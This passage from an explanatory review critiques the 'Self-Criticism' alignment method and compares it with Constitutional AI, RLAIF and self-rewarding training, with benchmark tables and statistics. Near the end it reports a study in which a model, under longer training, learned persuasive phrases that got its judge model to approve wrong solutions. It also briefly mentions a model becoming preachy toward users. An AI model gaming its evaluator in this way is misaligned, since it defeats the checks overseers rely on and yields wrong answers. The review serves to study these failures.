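Tan and colleagues next checked whether the training had damaged the model's general abilities. They ran 23 standard tests with no examples in the prompt (zero-shot), with one, and with a few. The zero-shot averages are close, at 0.528 for SFT, 0.521 for Self-Criticism and 0.531 for RLHF. The individual scores are much less alike:

| Zero-shot accuracy | SFT | Self-Criticism | RLHF |
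|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 0.769 | 0.520 | 0.780 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.176 | 0.111 | 0.169 |
| LAMBADA, OpenAI version (last word of a passage) | 0.513 | 0.456 | 0.518 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.314 | 0.406 | 0.394 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 0.500 | 0.673 | 0.481 |

RLHF stayed within about three points of SFT on every test except OpenBookQA. Self-Criticism raised some scores and lowered others by large amounts, and the gains and losses happened to cancel out. This difference may be partly because RLHF usually includes a penalty for drifting from the SFT model, while Self-Criticism does not.

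Some of these changes in score probably reflect the form of the answers more than the model's ability. QNLI has two possible answers, so 0.520 is close to guessing, but the SFT model also falls to 0.509 when the prompt includes one example. WSC in its usual form has only 104 items, and a model can score about 0.63 by always giving the more common of two answers. The drop in TriviaQA is more worrying for a method meant to promote honesty, since the model lost more than a third of its correct answers. However, form could matter there too, because a model that tends to write full sentences could score lower on a test that expects only a name.

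The average covers only the 20 tests scored by accuracy, so it omits ReCoRD and DROP, two reading tests scored by F1, and CoLA, a grammar test scored by a correlation. Leaving them out is defensible because the scales differ, but Self-Criticism does worse than SFT on all three in the zero-shot setting. On ReCoRD, it scores 0.804, compared with 0.888 for SFT.

With a few examples in the prompt, Self-Criticism has the best average, 0.491 against 0.477 for SFT and 0.479 for RLHF. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that Self-Criticism preserves the ability to learn from examples. But its lead over SFT comes from three tests (WSC, OpenBookQA and WiC, which is about word meanings), and it is slightly behind SFT on average across the other 17. All three models also do worse with a few examples than with none, so "preserves" overstates the result.

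A bigger problem is that the results don't include the original Bloomz model. An alignment tax is a loss relative to the model before training, and every model compared here has already had some training. We can conclude from the figures that Self-Criticism and SFT have about the same alignment tax on average, but not that the tax is small.

### Does the method need a large model?

Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison with SFT at all three sizes. The improvements from Self-Criticism were:

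| Model size | Rise in GPT-3.5 score | Rise in Excellent | Fall in Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 million | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 7.1 billion | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The paper concludes that the method relies largely on abilities that emerge with scale. The largest model gained most on two of the three measures. It also started with far fewer failures, so its drop from 0.17 to 0.06 is proportionally much larger than the smallest model's drop from 0.71 to 0.60. But the middle model gained less than the smallest on every measure. A single jump between the two largest of three sizes is weak evidence for a general rule about scale, and even weaker evidence for an ability that appears suddenly.

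The 7-billion-parameter results also differ from those in the main comparison, and the paper doesn't explain why. The SFT model scores 3.12 here, compared with 3.56 in the main comparison, and Self-Criticism scores 3.41, compared with 3.87. The share of SFT answers rated Excellent is 0.29 here and 0.38 in the main comparison. This should be the same model, yet the difference of nine percentage points is as large as RLHF's advantage over SFT in the main comparison. In two sets of human ratings for the SFT models, the shares each add up to only 0.98, a larger shortfall than rounding can explain.

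Still, the gain in GPT-3.5 score over SFT is almost the same in both comparisons, 0.31 and 0.29. The human results are stronger here too. If there were again 200 ratings per system, the fall in failures would have z ≈ 3.4 and the rise in Excellent answers z ≈ 3.1, both very unlikely to arise by chance. The improvement over SFT is therefore quite likely real, though answer length could account for some of it. Only one comparison supports parity with RLHF.

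Tan and colleagues name two limitations: they didn't test the method on machine-generated instruction data, and it depends on scale. The dependence on scale is plausible because the method needs a competent judge, and Lee and colleagues found that agreement with human preferences between summaries rose from 62.7% for their smallest judge to 78.0% for their largest. Tan and colleagues measured judging accuracy only at 7 billion parameters. The same test on the two smaller models would have shown whether weak judging held them back.

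## How it differs from Constitutional AI and RLAIF

Researchers had replaced human judgments with a model's before Self-Criticism. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to be harmless without any human labels of harm. The wider approach became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and Lee and colleagues at Google compared it directly with RLHF.

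Tan and colleagues did not run Constitutional AI or RLAIF, and they cite Constitutional AI only once, in a list of references. The three groups' scores come from different models, tasks and raters, so the designs are easier to compare than the results.

| | Self-Criticism | Constitutional AI | RLAIF (Lee and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | The model itself | A separate feedback model | Usually a larger, ready-made model |
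| By what standard | "More helpful, honest, and harmless", with ten examples | One of 16 written principles, drawn at random | A question or rating instructions for each task |
| Human comparisons | 10 | 135,296, all about helpfulness | None, apart from any examples in the prompt |
| What the judgments train | The model, through SFT | A preference model, used for reinforcement learning | A reward model, used for reinforcement learning |

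### Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI starts with a model that RLHF has made helpful but not harmless. In the supervised stage, the model answers a prompt meant to provoke bad behaviour. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. When then asked to identify what is harmful in its answer, the model writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. Finally, it rewrites the answer to advise against the idea.

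Each critique and revision follows one of 16 principles. Bai and colleagues generated four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts, then fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the revisions and ordinary helpful answers.

The reinforcement-learning stage is closer to RLHF. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a feedback model chooses between them according to a principle. One principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The feedback model's choices produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, which Bai and colleagues mixed with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. They trained a preference model (another name for a reward model) on the mixture and used it for reinforcement learning.

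Constitutional AI saves human labour only on harmlessness, whereas Self-Criticism also replaces nearly all the human comparisons for helpfulness.

Constitutional AI's supervised stage is the nearest counterpart to Self-Criticism, because both fine-tune a model on rewritten answers. Crowdworkers found the model from this stage less helpful than both RLHF models in the study, and more harmful than the one trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. After reinforcement learning, the model was more harmless than either RLHF model. The supervised stage's results are only a weak reason to doubt that SFT on rewritten answers can replace RLHF, because the stage had no judge to choose the better answers and Bai and colleagues meant it mainly as preparation for reinforcement learning.

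### Does leaving out the critique matter?

Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a revision without a critique first. Including the critique raised the harmlessness scores that a preference model gave to smaller models' revisions, but it made little difference for large models. Even at 52 billion parameters, the critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, yet the revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers.

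Self-Criticism doesn't have the model write a critique, and its largest model had about 7 billion parameters, so it may have left out critiques at the model sizes where they help most. The evidence for this is indirect, because Bai and colleagues prompted their models to revise answers, while Tan and colleagues trained theirs on thousands of pairs of worse and better answers. That training might teach some of what a critique would supply. A critique, like a final check, also catches only mistakes that the model can recognise.

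### Written principles and an undefined standard

Anyone can read Constitutional AI's principles, and its developers can edit them when the model misbehaves. Bai and colleagues found that too much training made their model preachy. It told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts. They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to improve the answers, although they did not measure the effect.

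It is less clear what a developer should change if a model trained with Self-Criticism becomes preachy. The judging prompt names three qualities without defining them, so their meaning has to come from the ten labelled examples, which Tan and colleagues do not publish.

Bai and colleagues scored harmlessness and helpfulness separately and found that each round of revision raised harmlessness but lowered helpfulness. Self-Criticism gives a single verdict on both, which could hide the same tradeoff.

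Written principles also have limits, because the model still has to interpret them, even though people can debate the wording. Bai and colleagues chose theirs ad hoc and used imprecise words such as "wise" and "ethical". Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, criticise helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as goals for alignment, whether the feedback comes from people or from AI.

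Self-Criticism also counts every verdict fully, even when the model is uncertain, whereas Constitutional AI trains its preference model on the feedback model's probabilities. If the feedback model gives one answer a 55% chance of being better, the training target is 55%. Bai and colleagues found that this worked much better than rounding every verdict to 0 or 1. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, it became overconfident, so they limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

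### What RLAIF achieved

Lee and colleagues provide the best evidence that AI judgments can replace human ones in reinforcement learning. In their main experiments, they used a large model, PaLM 2 L, to compare pairs of answers and trained a much smaller one, PaLM 2 XS, on the results. They trained a second version of the smaller model on human comparisons and had people evaluate both versions.

| Human evaluation | RLAIF | RLHF | SFT |
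|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred over SFT's | 71% | 73% | – |
| The same, corrected for length | 59% | 61% | – |
| Helpful dialogue preferred over SFT's | 63% | 64% | – |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% | – |
| Harmless answers | 88% | 76% | 64% |

RLAIF matched RLHF on the first two tasks and beat it on harmlessness. Yet the reward model trained on AI labels agreed with people on slightly fewer held-out harmlessness pairs than the one trained on human labels (69.7% versus 72.1%). A judge's agreement with people is therefore an uncertain guide to how good the final model will be, and this applies to Self-Criticism's judge too.

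To correct for length, Lee and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts a rater's choice from the ratio of the two answers' lengths, then calculated the win rate for answers of equal length. RLAIF's summaries averaged 164 characters, about a quarter longer than SFT's 132, and the correction cut RLAIF's win rate against SFT from 71% to 59%. Self-Criticism's summaries were probably about 70% longer than those of its SFT baseline. However, length mattered much less in helpful dialogue.

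These experiments don't test whether a model can learn from its own judgments, because the judge was much larger than the model being trained. Some of the improvement could be knowledge transferred from the larger model.

Lee and colleagues came closer to Self-Criticism's premise with a variant that has no reward model. For helpful dialogue, they used exactly the same checkpoint (a saved set of model weights) as the judge and as the starting point for training. The judge rated each answer y to a prompt x from 1 to 10, and the score was the average rating weighted by the judge's probabilities:

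s(y | x) = Σᵢ i · P(i | y, x).

If the judge gave equal probability to ratings of 7 and 9, for example, the answer scored 8. Reinforcement learning then trained the model to write answers with higher scores. People preferred the trained model's answers to those of the starting model 66% of the time.

So a model can improve by learning from its own judgments, at least in helpfulness. The result may not carry over to Self-Criticism, which collects one set of verdicts and trains on the winning answers, whereas reinforcement learning keeps scoring new answers as the model changes. The 66% is also not corrected for length. On summaries, that correction reduced the same variant's win rate from 74% to 65%.

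Lee and colleagues' results also make it unclear whether the ten examples in Self-Criticism's judging prompt help. Two examples raised PaLM 2 L's agreement with people on harmlessness from 69.4% to 72.1%, but eight lowered its agreement on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%. Tan and colleagues do not report how well their judge did with fewer examples or none.

### Position bias

A judge may favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. To measure this position bias, Lee and colleagues showed their judges each pair of summaries in both orders. A judge that considers only content should pick the same summary both times. The largest judge picked the same *position* both times in 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so in 56%. In nearly all of those cases, the smallest judge chose whichever summary came second.

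Suppose a judge sees each pair once, in random order. When position decides the verdict, the judge is right half the time. If position decides a share s of the pairs, its accuracy can be at most

(1 − s) + s/2 = 1 − s/2.

With s = 0.56, the limit is 72%, even if every other verdict is correct.

Lee and colleagues dealt with position bias by having the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the probabilities. Suppose a judge gives an answer a 40% chance of being better when it comes first and 80% when it comes second. The average is 60%, so that answer wins. If the bias adds as much in one position as it takes away in the other, averaging removes it completely. The method requires one extra judgment per pair.

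Tan and colleagues do not report doing this, although a small judge needs it most. Omitting it would affect their training stages differently. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so a verdict based on position is effectively a random choice between them. In the rewriting step, such pairs add noise without consistently favouring one kind of answer. The round that trains the judge is more vulnerable because the model can learn the position preference from the pseudo-labels.

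Tan and colleagues don't report whether their test pairs were in random order. If the order was random, their judge's accuracy of 79.7% implies, by the formula above, that position decided at most 41% of the pairs.

### How far a model's own judgment can carry training

Two papers from 2024 took the idea of a model as its own judge further. Both used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a reward model. Let π be the model in training and π_ref a fixed reference model. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

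−log σ(β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]).

This is the reward-model loss from RLHF, with the reward replaced by a constant β times the change in the model's own log-probability. It raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. Self-Criticism uses the rejected answer only in the rewriting prompt, so training doesn't directly make that answer less likely.

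*Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents Self-Judge, which trains one 7-billion-parameter model both to answer and to judge. It reports that, with GPT-4 as the evaluator, the model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 44.9% of the time, compared with 33.5% for RLHF and 24.8% for SFT. Self-Judge averaged over both answer orders, but it learned to judge from a full set of human comparisons rather than ten. Even so, its judge agreed with people on only about 68% of held-out helpfulness pairs from hh-rlhf, the data set on which Tan and colleagues report almost 80% for a model of similar size. The two tests may have used different parts of the data, but the gap is another reason to treat the higher figure with caution.

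In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a 70-billion-parameter model write four answers to each instruction, score them out of five, and train on the best and worst. Training on human-derived judging examples had first raised the model's judging accuracy from 65.1% to 78.7%. Two rounds of self-training then raised it only to 81.7%. The average answer more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues did no safety evaluation.

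They found that adding only good answers to the training data did not help, while training on pairs did. This is their most relevant result for Self-Criticism, whose last stage trains only on answers that are supposed to be good.

More recent work gives a clearer idea of when such training can succeed. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a simplified version in which the reward is the log-probability that the model gives its own answer. Their central quantity is

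κ₀ = E[1 / π₀(y* | x)],

where π₀ is the starting model, y* is its most probable answer to prompt x, and E is the average over prompts. A model that spreads its probability over many answers has a large κ₀. For the hardest problems, the failure rate after a single round is at least of the order of

√(κ₀ log|Π| / n),

where n is the number of training samples and |Π| the number of models that training could produce. Suppose the most probable answer has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9. Its total probability is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, which makes κ₀ about 38,000. Self-Criticism's judge labelled only about 4,500 pairs.

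Fu and colleagues prove that the influence of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially over repeated rounds. They assume that training can reach the ideal model for each round's objective, and that the most probable answer always keeps some minimum probability and a clear lead over the second most probable.

The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because "success" means only that the model becomes confident in the answer it already rated highest. A model that was 99% sure of a flourless cheesecake recipe containing flour would count as a success. The theory also doesn't apply directly to Self-Criticism, which uses prompted verdicts instead of raw probabilities.

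Training on prompted judgments can improve accuracy. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), Rentschler and Roberts trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, with a reward based on the model's own answer to the question "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did in training with the true answers. Some of the gain may have come from learning to put the answer in the required box, because the scoring program read only boxed answers. Rentschler and Roberts note that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published a similar approach at about the same time.

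With longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", which led the judge model to approve wrong solutions. The collapse still happened with four different judge models, but was largely prevented by showing the judge the true answer in 1% of cases.

Self-Criticism makes a single pass and never optimises against a live judge, and this simplicity gives the model much less opportunity to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Tan and colleagues suggest repeating the cycle as an option, but this calls for caution because it could give the model more opportunity to do so. Showing the judge the true answer would be harder here, because most questions about helpfulness or harmlessness don't have one.

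### Does a judge favour its own answers?

Researchers have often found that language models prefer their own answers to those of other models, but recent work disputes how much of this preference is real bias. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated four earlier studies with a control. They took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's and replaced the judge's answer with a similarly poor one from another model. If the judge is just as likely to choose the replacement, it is misjudging quality rather than favouring itself.

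Only 10.4% of the apparent bias exceeded the control. On a general-knowledge test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 35.5%, just 0.3 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Some larger models showed a real preference for their own answers. Llama 3.3 70B gave its inferior answers an average probability of 65.4%, and 23.3 points of that remained after the control.

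Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) take the bias more seriously in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. They tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models had scored as practically equal, and found that more capable models were often no less biased. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since both find that some self-preference remains after a control and that greater capability does not reliably remove it.

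In Self-Criticism, the judge compares two answers that it wrote itself, so a preference for its own work favors neither. The danger is ordinary misjudgment, which Roytburg and colleagues found to be common on questions that the judge had answered badly. Reliable judgments are also most important to Self-Criticism on those questions.

If developers added the missing final check, the judge would compare its own rewrite with a human-written answer, so self-preference would matter. Yang and colleagues found that having judges compare answers on one quality at a time reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. Self-Criticism could do the same by asking about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness separately, which would also show the trade-offs between them.
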